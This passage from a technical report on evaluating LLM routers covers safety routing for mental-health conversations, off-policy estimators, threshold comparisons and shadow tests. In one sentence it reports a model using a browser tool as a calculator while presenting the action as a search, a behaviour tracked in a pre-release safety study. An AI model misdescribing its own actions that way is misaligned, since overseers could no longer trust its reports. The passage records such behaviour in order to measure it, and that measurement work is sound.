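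Long sessions also give the router more chances to catch a risky conversation. If its misses were independent, a router that catches 60% of risky messages would catch 94% of conversations with three of them. But the misses may be correlated, because a router that misses hints could miss every risky message from a person who only hints at what they mean.

### OpenAI's tests of sensitive conversations

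OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published on 27 October 2025, compares the safety of the 3 October update to ChatGPT's default model with that of the 15 August version. Language models graded the answers. The share that broke no OpenAI policy rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on a new mental health test covering delusions, psychosis and mania. It rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on another new test, for emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and from 87.4% to 93.3% on an existing test of messages that express an intent to self-harm.

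OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Choosing such cases makes sense for finding faults, but it inflates the measured improvement. If a model fails at random on half of all difficult prompts and a tester keeps only the failures, the same model will pass about half of the kept prompts on a second run without having improved.

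OpenAI's companion post, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), adds clinicians' ratings and estimates from live traffic. OpenAI claims a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fall short of its desired behaviour. The table lists this claim with the other results.

| | Psychosis or mania and related concerns | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
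| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Undesired responses in automated tests, August to October | 73% to 8% | 23% to 9% | 50% to 3% |
| Estimated reduction in live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Reduction judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The automated tests show relative improvements of 89% for mental health and 94% for emotional reliance, both larger than the estimates from live traffic. For suicide and self-harm, the improvement is 61%, slightly below the live estimate. The clinicians' figures do not verify these improvements, because they compare the new model with GPT-4o rather than the August version of GPT-5. They also come from challenging conversations, with 507 to 677 responses in each area.

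The live estimates depend on finding the sensitive conversations first. OpenAI calls its prevalence figures initial estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them significantly. Suppose 0.05% of messages are risky and a classifier has 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. It will flag 1.05% of messages, about 21 times the true share. A tester who knows both error rates can correct for this, but one who mistakenly believes the false positive rate is 0.9% will estimate that 0.16% of messages are risky, about three times the true share.

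Experts also disagree about what the right answer is. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. If half the responses were desirable, random ratings would agree 50% of the time. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses with a shared rubric. Reliability was poor, at 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, and the psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that the disagreement came from different clinical philosophies, so averaging more ratings would not remove it.

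A router's test set needs labels for whether each conversation is risky, and experts agree on that somewhat more often than on how severe the risk is. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of clinicians gave the same answer to 82% of questions about identifying suicide risk but chose the same severity level only 66% of the time. Testing a router that switches only for acute distress requires severity labels. If 10% of the conversations labelled acute are not acute, a perfect router would be marked wrong on those and score only 90% for sensitivity.

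OpenAI's two documents evaluate answers and don't report the router's sensitivity or false positive rate. According to the post, OpenAI had also begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. OpenAI attributes the estimated reduction in live traffic for suicide and self-harm to the new model and additional safeguards together, so the estimate cannot show how much routing contributed.

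### When the other model answers no better

A correct flag helps only if the receiving model gives a better answer than the original model would have. In the example with a base rate of 0.1%, suppose the original model answers 80% of the 950 correctly flagged requests safely and the receiving model answers 95% safely. The router adds about 143 safe answers per million requests. If the receiving model also answers only 80% safely, the router adds none, even though its sensitivity is still 95%. If the receiving model does two percentage points worse on harmless requests, the 9,990 false flags produce about 200 more bad answers.

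Detecting a crisis and responding well to it are separate abilities. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) asked three models to sort 206 messages by type of crisis, and gpt-4o-mini agreed best with four human experts. They then had five models answer 2,044 messages. On suicidal ideation, gpt-4o-mini had the lowest average score, 3.67 out of 5, and gpt-5-nano had the highest, 4.93. Because gpt-4o-mini was also the judge, the scores depend partly on its abilities, although favouritism towards its own answers would not explain its low score. The ranking also depends on the measure. On the same messages, grok-4-fast had a higher average than gpt-4o-mini, but 6.4% of its answers received the lowest rating, harmful, compared with 1.1% of gpt-4o-mini's.

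In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, because such models follow its safety guidelines more consistently. Results from K-Bench suggest testing that assumption for each pair of models. Vowels and colleagues compared 125 configurations of 33 models in conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Higher reasoning settings did not improve results on average. Scores for handling risk ranged from 52 to 96, so the choice of receiving model could matter much more than its reasoning setting. However, the reasoning result compares settings of the same model, so it does not rule out a benefit from moving a user from a quick model to a different reasoning model.

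OpenAI's clinician ratings are the most relevant evidence for a user whom the router moves from GPT-4o to GPT-5, because they compare answers from those two models. But OpenAI chose the rated conversations for their difficulty, and a router may flag different ones. Routers detect open statements of distress more easily than hints, and the original model may already handle open statements well. A better test would have both models answer every labelled conversation, then compare their answers only where the router would have switched.

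### Invented users and slow build-up

Real conversations about suicide are rare and private, so many tests use a language model to play the distressed user. K-Bench has GPT-4o play 200 patients in conversations of up to 20 turns. To check realism, Vowels and colleagues compared the simulated patients with 50 real conversations and found substantial overlap. But the original studies had excluded users at risk, so the comparison is better evidence of realism for the harmless cases than for the risky ones, which are needed to measure sensitivity.

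Synthetic conversations differ from real ones in ways that could affect a classifier. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found that they contained more repetition and more expressions of uncertainty, and that the largest differences were in emotion. Repeating a worry gives the router several chances to detect it, so tests on synthetic conversations may overstate the router's sensitivity.

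Asking clinicians whether each conversation seems realistic is not enough. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) notes that each conversation can look plausible while the collection differs from real use, for example by containing too few people who write in fragments. *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of chatbots with simulated users, says that clinicians may compare the conversations with therapy transcripts, although people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

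Some real users also write in ways that a test designer would be unlikely to invent. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user of Ash who had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of suicidal intent. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier flagged nothing, but the chatbot recognised the code from earlier messages and offered crisis resources.

Testing single messages can miss unsafe answers that come later in a conversation. In *TAF-MED* (2026), models answered three successive messages from people who said they intended to treat themselves. Of 2,915 conversations with a safe first answer, 61.4% later included an unsafe one. The study tested models, not routers, but a router that checks only the first message could not reroute the conversation later.

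A single label is too coarse for a long conversation. Suppose an expert judges that the risk was clear by message 12, but the router switches at message 25. Scoring the conversation as a whole would count this as a success, even though the original model answered 13 messages that should have gone to another model. Experts can instead mark the first message where they would want a switch, and testers can report the router's delay after that message alongside its sensitivity.

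Warning signs can also be spread over separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety summaries that carry relevant facts from one conversation to another. OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others in tests that imitated high-risk cases spanning several conversations. The post does not give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how many responses were still unsafe. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which leaves 70% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10%.

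### Misses that nobody labels

Once a router is in service, reviewers usually label only the conversations it flags, so they can measure its precision but don't see what it misses. Adding a second detector reveals some of the misses. In the Ash audit, the language-model judge led clinicians to 80 sessions with signs of suicide risk or self-harm that the app's classifier had missed. The chatbot had still offered crisis resources in 77 of them.

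The judge also misses some cases, so Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 random sessions without seeing the software's verdicts. Six sessions contained signs of risk, and the judge had flagged all six, for a measured sensitivity of 100% (95% confidence interval 54% to 100%). The chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six, and the sample puts an upper limit of 0.5% on the share of all sessions in which a person at risk received none. But only 1% of the sampled sessions contained signs of risk, so that limit alone would still allow the system to fail half of the people who needed help. The audit also covered only users who had agreed to share their data.

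A general chatbot would need a much larger sample. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, so a random sample of 600 messages would usually contain none. Testers would have to label about 200,000 messages to find 100. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends combining several days of data or dividing content into groups when violations are very rare. Testers can label more of the conversations that score just below the router's threshold, then weight the results by each group's share of traffic.

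This saves labels only if the missed conversations have unusually high scores. A message in a private code may score no higher than a question about dinner. In the example with a million requests and a base rate of 0.1%, the router misses 50 of them, or about one in 20,000 unflagged requests.

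## Estimating a new router from the logs of an old one

A deployed router's logs contain evidence that a benchmark can't supply. They record real requests, the model that answered each one, and often what the user did next, such as rating the answer, asking again or leaving. Off-policy evaluation uses these logs to judge a new router, but it has to correct for the choices of the logging policy, which is the routing policy that produced the logs.

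### Weighting the logged outcomes

The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting. A propensity is the probability that the logging policy gives a particular request to a particular model. If the old router sent one hard request in ten to the fast model, each of those requests has to stand for ten. In general, the method multiplies each logged outcome by the new policy's probability of that choice, divides it by the logging policy's, and takes the average:

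$$\hat{V}_{\text{IPW}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\,Y_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of logged requests, $a_i$ is the model that answered request $x_i$, $Y_i$ is the outcome, $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_0$ is the logging policy. To see why this works, take a single request and average over the choices that the logging policy might have made:

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,Y_x(a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,Y_x(a)$$

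The old probabilities cancel, leaving the outcome expected under the new policy. Averaging over all requests gives the policy's value, $V(\pi)$.

Suppose an operator has logs of 1,000 requests, 800 easy and 200 hard, and wants to know how often the fast model would succeed if it answered them all. The old router sent the fast model 90% of the easy requests and 10% of the hard ones. The fast model succeeded on 95% of the easy requests it received and 40% of the hard ones.

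| | Requests | Sent to the fast model | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 720 | 684 | 1.11 | 760 |
| Hard | 200 | 20 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 | 692 | | 840 |

The fast model succeeded on 692 of its 740 requests in the logs, or 93.5%. The weighted estimate is 840 out of 1,000, or 84%, which is correct for a model that succeeds on 95% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones. The 260 requests that went to the reasoning model get a weight of zero because the new policy would never send them to that model.

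The correction makes the estimate less precise. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, where $w_i$ is the weight of request $i$:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, this is $1{,}000^2 / 2{,}889$, or about 346, so the 1,000 logged requests give about as much information as 346 equally weighted ones. Even that is optimistic here, because the requests with the largest weights also have the least predictable outcomes. The weighted estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, compared with about 3.9 points for a sample of 346. One more success among the 20 hard requests would raise the estimate by one point.

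Analysts often cap large weights to make the estimate vary less. In this example, a cap of 5 would halve the contribution of the hard requests and lower the estimate to 80%, making it more precise but inaccurate.

### Choices the old router never made

If the old router sent every hard request to the reasoning model, the logs would contain no hard requests answered by the fast model, so weighting could not estimate its success rate on them. The easy requests would still contribute 760 successes, but the 200 hard ones might all fail or all succeed. The fast model's overall success rate could therefore be anywhere from 76% to 96%. More logs of the same kind would not narrow this range, because its width is the share of requests that the old router never sends to the fast model, which is 20% here.

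Bounds like these can be enough to make a decision. If the current router succeeds on 97% of requests, the operator can reject the new policy without another test. If it succeeds on 90%, the operator needs more evidence or an extra assumption. One such assumption is that the fast model does no better than the reasoning model on hard requests. If the reasoning model succeeds on 70% of those requests, the upper bound falls to 90%. Frauen and colleagues suggest exploring such bounds, a method called partial identification, when routing logs are not enough to produce a single estimate.

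The effective sample size can't be used to detect that hard requests are missing from the fast model's logs. Without them, the 720 easy requests would all have the same weight, and the effective sample size would rise from 346 to 720 even though the estimate would be worse. Adding up the weights would expose the problem, because the total should be close to the number of requests, 1,000, but would be only 800.

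*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports the same failure when evaluating language models from another model's answers. The study used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and treated each complete answer as the choice. Evening out the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the data to over 80%, but the weighted estimates still ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. The old model rarely wrote the sort of answer the new one would. A router's choice is much simpler because it picks from a short list of models, and Landesberg and Narayan accept that logs may still work for small sets of choices. But if the new router adds a model that the old one never used, the logs contain none of that model's answers.

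Overlap is also missing when a router always makes the same choice for the same request. The router in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, for example, chooses at random during training but always picks its highest-scoring model once deployed. Every propensity in the deployment logs is then zero or one, so the logs cover the new router's choices only on requests where it agrees with the old one, and switching routers would change nothing on those requests.

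Logs from several successive routers can help estimate a new one. Suppose one version sent 1% of hard requests to the fast model, and a later version, which handled the same number of requests, sent 19%. Dividing by the probability under the router that handled each request gives weights of 100 and about 5. *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative that divides by the average probability, here 10%, giving every such request a weight of 10. This suits a router that changes often, as the GPT-5 router did under continuous training, provided the models and the requests of each kind stayed much the same between versions.

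### What the logs have to record

Because a router is software, its operator can record the exact probability of every choice, which a researcher working from medical records usually can't do. However, the logs must include the probability that a model answered the request, which can differ from the probability that the router selected it. A usage limit or a full pool of servers may change the model after the router has chosen. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in advertising systems, where later steps such as caching and audience targeting change which advertisement appears without leaving a record, and concludes that ordinary propensity weighting does not work there.

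An operator who did not record the probabilities can try to estimate them afterwards. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) did this for a health-coaching assistant by training classifiers to predict the tool and reply style the assistant had used. In a pilot of 23 sessions, the estimated probabilities for tools had an average calibration error of about 16 percentage points. Errors of that size matter most for rare choices. If the true probability is 10% and the estimate is 26%, the weight falls from 10 to less than 4.

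The logs also need to include everything that influenced both the router's choice and the outcome. Suppose half of hard requests have an attachment, and the old router sent the fast model 2% of those and 18% of the rest. The fast model succeeds on 4% of hard requests with an attachment and 44% of those without. If the logs omit attachments, an analyst sees that the fast model received 10% of hard requests and succeeded on 40% of them, just as in the first example, and again estimates 84%. But the fast model would succeed on only 24% of all hard requests, so the true figure is 80.8%. The analyst could not detect the error from the logs. Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to remove this kind of bias from routing data.

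Tsiourvas and colleagues also assume that the model chosen for one request does not affect the outcome of another. This assumption can easily fail in conversations. A poor answer from the fast model may lead to two follow-up questions, which appear in the logs as separate requests, perhaps easy ones with good outcomes. Treating the whole conversation as one unit avoids this error, but logged waiting times, like those stored for replay, still don't apply to a policy that changes the load on the servers.

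Finally, some outcomes may be missing. If only a few users rate their answers, weighting by the router's probabilities corrects for which model each user got, but not for which users chose to leave a rating.

### Predicting the missing outcomes

In the direct method, an analyst trains a statistical model on the logs to predict the outcome from the request and the chosen model, then averages its predictions for the choices the new policy would make. The method doesn't use propensities, so the estimate has no extreme weights, but it depends on predictions for cases that the logs may barely cover.

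Suppose the predictor is accurate on easy requests but predicts that the fast model will succeed on 60% of hard ones, when the true figure is 40%. The direct method then estimates $0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 88\%$, which is four percentage points too high.

Doubly robust estimation starts from the same predictions and uses the weighted logs to correct their errors:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat{r}(x_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\bigl(Y_i - \hat{r}(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

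The function $\hat{r}$ gives the predicted outcome. In the example, it predicted 12 successes among the 20 hard requests that went to the fast model, but the logs contain only eight. Each of the four missing successes has a weight of 10, so the correction removes 40 successes per 1,000 requests and lowers the estimate from 88% to 84%.

The name refers to the two ways the method can succeed. If the probabilities are right, the correction fixes bad predictions, as it did here. If the predictions are right, their errors average zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If both the probabilities and the predictions are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. For example, if the logs had recorded the probability for hard requests as 20% instead of 10%, the correction would have removed only two points and left the estimate at 86%.

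Good predictions also make the estimate more precise. In the example, accurate predictions for both kinds of request would reduce the margin of error from 6 points to about 4.7. Most of the remaining margin comes from having only 20 hard requests to learn from.

Evidence is mixed on whether the correction is worth adding. Malmir and colleagues tested it on production traffic at Meta, using a predictor trained to concentrate on the cases that new policies would create. The predictor picked the best policy most often when combined with a doubly robust correction. The correction did not help in Landesberg and Narayan's test, where the direct method ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly and the doubly robust method ranked 94.1% correctly. Their direct method generated new answers from each model and scored them with a calibrated judge, while the correction relied on old answers that had little in common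 with the new ones. A router that chooses among the same few models with recorded probabilities should benefit more from the correction, because its weights are exact and need not be large.

Malmir and colleagues also derive a rule for deciding when to stop relying on logs. It is based on the share of a new policy's choices that the logging policy rarely or never made. The operator can choose between policies offline when this share is small, but should run an A/B test when it is large. For a router, the operator would calculate the share by running the new policy on logged requests and counting the choices that the old router rarely or never made.

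### Adding a little randomness

An operator can create overlap by routing a small share of traffic at random. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for choosing the artwork that promotes a film or series. For a small fraction of traffic, Netflix picks among the candidate images at random with known probabilities and records the probability of each pick. Kong and colleagues consider these exact records the most important factor in making offline measurements track live results.

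Suppose a service with a million requests, in the same mix as before, routes 1% of them by coin toss between the fast and reasoning models. About 2,000 of the 10,000 randomised requests are hard. The coin toss sends about 1,000 of these to the fast model, compared with 200 under the old router. If the reasoning model succeeds on 70% of hard requests and the fast model on 40%, sending the additional 800 to the fast model causes about 240 more failures. In return, no weight exceeds 2, and the operator can estimate the all-fast policy's success rate to within about 1.9 points. The operator can also use the same data to evaluate any other policy that chooses between the two models, although policies that differ on only a few requests will be hard to tell apart.

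Randomised logging need not give every model the same probability of being chosen. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, published in 2026, examines how to choose the logging probabilities that minimise the error of later weighted estimates, even when the firm does not yet know which policies it will evaluate. An operator that already has a new router in mind can concentrate the randomisation on requests where the old and new routers disagree.

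Offline gains on parts of a service may not produce a detectable live gain across the whole service. Netflix tested a single model trained for five types of display instead of a separate model for each. Offline, it improved the weighted reward by 2.2% on one type and 1.7% on another, and changed it by at most 0.3% on the rest. An A/B test lasting at least four weeks found no significant improvement in the overall measure of how members discovered titles. A version that also used information from the images improved that measure by 0.127%. The live test used an overall measure because members see several types of display in one session, so the offline estimates for each type may still have been right.

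Randomisation is harder to justify for a safety router. Sending some harmless conversations to the safer model costs money and may lower quality, but it lets the operator measure the harm done by false flags. Measuring the benefit of correct flags would require leaving some people in apparent distress with the model the operator considers less safe. An operator that refuses to do this will have no logged outcomes from the original model on flagged conversations, so the logs will lack the overlap needed to evaluate a policy that flags fewer.

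### Requests on either side of a threshold

A router with a fixed threshold provides some evidence without randomisation. Suppose the router scores each request's difficulty from 0 to 1 and sends everything at 0.70 or above to the reasoning model. Requests that score 0.69 and 0.71 should be almost equally difficult, but different models answer them. If the success rate jumps from 74% just below the threshold to 82% just above it, the reasoning model improves success by about eight points for requests near the threshold. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

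The analyst has to choose how wide a band of scores around the threshold to include. A wider band contains more requests but makes the two sides less alike. Suppose the success rate falls by one point for every 0.01 increase in the score, whichever model answers. Comparing requests from 0.65 to 0.70 with those from 0.70 to 0.75 would then understate the eight-point difference by five points, because scores in the upper band are 0.05 higher on average. Analysts usually correct for this by fitting a line to the results on each side and comparing the two lines at 0.70. In a band so narrow that the slope doesn't matter, 500 requests on each side would give a margin of error of about five points.

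The comparison fails if something else changes at the threshold, such as the length limit on answers, or if users can push their requests just over it. A user who has learned that "think hard" raises the score may differ in other ways from one who hasn't. The analyst should also analyze each version of the router separately, since a score of 0.70 may mean something different after retraining.

The result applies only to requests near the threshold, which is enough to evaluate a small adjustment. If 2% of requests score between 0.70 and 0.72, moving the threshold to 0.72 would lower overall success by about 0.16 points. The result is little help in predicting the effect of sending every request to one model. For a safety router, the requests near the threshold are the ambiguous ones, so the comparison can show what fallback does for them but not for the clearest emergencies.

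### Learning from partial feedback

The same logs can also train a new router. BaRP, the router proposed in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (October 2025), is designed to learn from such partial results. On five familiar tasks, it averaged 73.6%, compared with 70.9% for the largest model. Averaged over familiar and unfamiliar tasks, it cost about a seventh as much.

BaRP's entire accuracy gain on the familiar tasks came from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which it scored 43.0% and the largest model scored 29.2%. On the other four tasks, BaRP averaged 81.2% and the largest model 81.3%. BaRP's lower cost is therefore a more consistent benefit than its higher accuracy.

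BaRP was trained on benchmarks that contained every model's result, with all but the chosen model's result hidden, rather than on the logs of a working router. Training went through the questions 100 times, choosing a model at random each time, so BaRP could learn how several models had done on the same question. A real log would give it only one result per request. The paper acknowledges that its static data differ from live feedback, and that the method treats routing as a single decision rather than as part of a conversation.

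Tsiourvas and colleagues also simulated their logs, by drawing one model for each prompt from complete benchmark results. Models that had answered correctly were only about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as those that had not. In their larger benchmark, which has 13 models, every model therefore had at least about a 3% chance on every prompt, which is much better overlap than a router with fixed choices would provide. However, the simulation made estimation harder in one respect, because the choice depended on whether each answer was correct, which an analyst with real logs would not know for the models that were not chosen. If the wording of the prompt did not fully predict correctness, then correctness was a hidden cause of both choice and outcome.

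When cost was ignored, a router trained without correcting for the biased selection scored 66.9 on that benchmark, while one trained on every model's results scored 86.0. Predicting each model's outcome separately raised the score from 66.9 to 83.3, so most of the improvement did not depend on weighting. Training a similar predictor on doubly robust estimates gave 83.5, and the best method, which optimised the routing decision directly, reached 85.0.

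### Tasks with many steps

When a router can choose a new model at every step of a task, the weight for the whole run is the product of the weights for all the steps. Suppose the old router would have made the new router's choice 70% of the time at each step. The chance that it made the same choice at every one of 50 steps is

$$0.7^{50} \approx 0.000000018$$

or about 2 in 100 million. A log of a million runs would probably contain no match, and a single match would have a weight of about 56 million. Over five steps, 17% of runs would match, and over ten steps, 2.8%.

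Small changes to a router are easier to evaluate. If the new router keeps the old probabilities at 47 of the 50 steps, the weights for those steps are all 1. With the same 70% chance of a match at each of the other three, 34% of runs would match. The text the models write doesn't affect the weights, because each model writes with the same probabilities whichever router selected it. But the logs must come from a router that sometimes switched models, because runs by a single model, like those Gonuguntla branched from, contain no switches to weight.

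Another approach weights individual situations instead of whole runs, by comparing how often the two policies reach a state and take a particular action there. This avoids multiplying ratios across every step of a run, but *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that situations the old policy rarely reached still get large weights, and those it never reached are missing from the logs. With agents that read and write text, almost every history is unique, so an analyst has to decide which histories count as the same situation.

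*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulator, or world model, from the logs instead of using weights. The world model learns how an environment such as a shopping site responds to an agent's actions. The new agent acts, the world model generates a compressed version of the next page, and the agent acts again. Another component predicts the reward. Averaging many simulated runs estimates the agent's performance without using the real site.

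They tested this in six comparisons on four sets of tasks, including web shopping and household chores. The simulated and real rankings had an average correlation of 0.82, where 1 means identical order. The best conventional method averaged 0.48, and some of its apparent success came from rounding errors. However, five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions of an agent, and in one of those the correlation had a 95% confidence interval from −0.91 to 1.00. The versions differed mainly in how often they acted at random, from never to always, which makes them much easier to tell apart than two good routers.

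Liu and colleagues measure only the ranking, so a company could not use the results to decide whether a new agent meets a minimum success rate. Errors can also build up over the simulated steps. The method needs the agent's internal representations, which a company usually cannot access when it routes requests to other providers' models.

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) addresses the case where the logs contain no answers from a new model. It starts with human-labelled answers from an old model and unlabelled answers from the new one, and turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. It then uses optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement, to give more weight to old answers that resemble the new ones. Language models judge the new answers, and the weighted human labels correct the judges' errors.

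On Chatbot Arena data, this method estimated GPT-4's win rate with an average error of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for a doubly robust estimate using the same combination of judges. With a simpler representation based on word counts and another way of combining the judges, it did worse than the doubly robust estimate, with an error of 11.4 points compared with 10.5.

The method assumes that judges make similar errors on answers with similar vectors. This may not hold, because Liu and colleagues note that two texts that differ by a single "not" can have nearly the same vector. For example, "the landlord may keep the deposit" and "the landlord may not keep the deposit" could have similar vectors but give a tenant opposite advice. Xiang and colleagues also evaluate only single questions and answers and leave longer interactions to future work, so their method does not solve the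 problem of weights that collapse over 50 steps.

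## Shadow tests on copies of live requests

A shadow test generates answers missing from the old router's logs. The operator copies live requests to the new router and runs the models it picks, while users still receive the old router's answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, calls this a passive test and an A/B test an active one. It recommends starting with the passive test where safety is at stake.

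### Two answers to one request

LiteLLM makes a gateway, software that passes an application's requests to models from several providers. Its Auto-Router sorts requests into four tiers of complexity and assigns a model to each tier. Lo, in *Shadow Evaluations*, and LiteLLM's *Evaluate on Your Traffic* explain how a customer can test the router on its own traffic:

1. The operator chooses an application, team or user, and the percentage of its requests to sample, such as 10%.
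2. The gateway sends each sampled request to the usual model and a copy to the router, which picks a model to answer the copy.
3. The user receives only the usual model's answer.
4. A language model compares the two answers, labelled A and B in random order, without knowing where each came from. It prefers one of them or declares a tie.
5. The software adds up the wins, losses and ties for each tier, along with the cost of the copies and the judging.

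The labels are random, so any preference the judge has for the first answer will help the router and the usual model equally often. This preference still makes real differences between them harder to detect.

A company that wants to replace one router with another can save money by recording both routers' choices for every request and generating a second answer only when they disagree. Ramp's *Shadow models* describes another kind of shadow test, which copies requests to as many as three chosen models. The resulting table of live requests and answers could be used for replay.

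LiteLLM's test can also run in reverse once a router is in service. Users receive answers from the model the router chooses, while copies of their requests go to a fixed model such as the flagship, the most capable and expensive one. Comparing the answers shows whether the router's choices are still good enough as requests and models change.

### What live requests add

A shadow test samples the current mix of requests, including scanned invoices, so the operator does not have to guess the proportions of that mix or reweight old results. The test has to run long enough to include the busy and quiet parts of the week.

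Live requests also include any earlier turns of the conversation, so they can reveal routing errors that a test set of single questions would miss. A follow-up such as "now do the same for the second one" may look simple to a router that reads only the latest message. In a test described in LiteLLM's *Public Benchmarks*, agreement on the complexity tier of such follow-ups was 14% when the classifier was given no earlier turns and 78% when it was given two.

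The new software also has to work with real data from the rest of the system. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a shadow test of software that checks an AI agent's output for signs of fabrication, such as repeated stock sentences. In offline tests, it caught all six faults and raised no false alarms on four harmless cases. On its first live run, it raised a false alarm about a star-rating field that about ten sources had good reason to repeat. This would have recurred every day, but the developers fixed the problem before the software could affect any output.

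Four harmless cases were too few to rule out such a fault, since a rule that misfired on half of all harmless cases would pass all four one time in 16. After the fix, the software ran for 26 days without flagging anything. That is good evidence against another daily false alarm, but a fault that occurred on one day in ten would have about a 6% chance of going unnoticed over that period. The 26 days also do not show that the software would catch a real fabrication in live use.

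### The user, the next message and the tools

Users never see the shadow answer, so the test cannot measure how they would react to it. It also cannot follow the conversation that the answer would have started, because every copy starts from a history that the old router helped to create. Suppose the new router sends the tenant's deposit question to a model that asks when the lease ended. The real user is replying to a different answer, so the next copied message will not contain the date.

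OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tests how well this kind of one-step copy predicts live behaviour, though for models rather than routers. An unreleased model writes a new final reply to recent conversations, and graders count undesired behaviours in the replies. After release, OpenAI compares the predicted rates with those in live traffic. Across several releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7.

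The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports more mixed results. For behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from difficult prompts. But across all 20 behaviours tracked for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same. Its worst prediction was for a model using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, where it predicted 1.7 instances per 100,000 turns and the actual rate was 35.2.

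Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live one. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This supports running shadow tests through the real serving path where possible. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the predictions. Not having the user's next message may therefore matter little for predicting how often these behaviours occur, but the result does not apply to predicting whether users come back or give up.

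Tools make requests harder to copy. If a request leads an agent to book a flight, a copy with full access to the same tools could book a second one. Blocking the tools prevents this but ends the test at the first booking attempt. LiteLLM has added support for judging turns with tool calls, but comparing two tool calls does not show what would happen after each one. Gonuguntla found the same problem with replay.

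OpenAI instead had a language model imitate the tools' responses when simulating coding agents, using 120,000 runs from its own employees. The simulator had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some outside data. Another model then tried to tell simulated runs from real ones. The simulated runs passed as real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these resources. A rate of 50% would mean that the model couldn't tell the two apart.

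Delays measured in shadow tests also need careful interpretation. According to Future AGI's *Shadow Experiments for LLM Traffic in Agent Command Center*, the product never streams the answers to shadow copies word by word, even when it streams the original, and it records any copy that takes over 30 seconds as an error. A reasoning model that takes 40 seconds to answer could therefore fail the test even if users would gladly wait that long.

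A small sample cannot show delays at full load either. Suppose the fast model's servers can complete ten requests a second, and the new router would send them nine. A shadow test on a tenth of traffic, using separate servers with the same capacity, would send 0.9 a second. In the simplest queueing model, the average time to complete a request is one divided by the spare capacity, which gives 0.11 seconds in the test and one second after release. Copying all requests would come closer to the real load, but the operator would have to pay for almost every answer twice.

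### What 88.1% means

LiteLLM ran its shadow test on its own traffic and reported that the router "matched or beat" the current model on 88.1% of 143 judged responses. These are a vendor's figures for its own product. The judging cost $1.55, or about one cent per pair. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge's verdict | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Router's answer better | 14 | 9.8% |
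| Tie | 112 | 78.3% |
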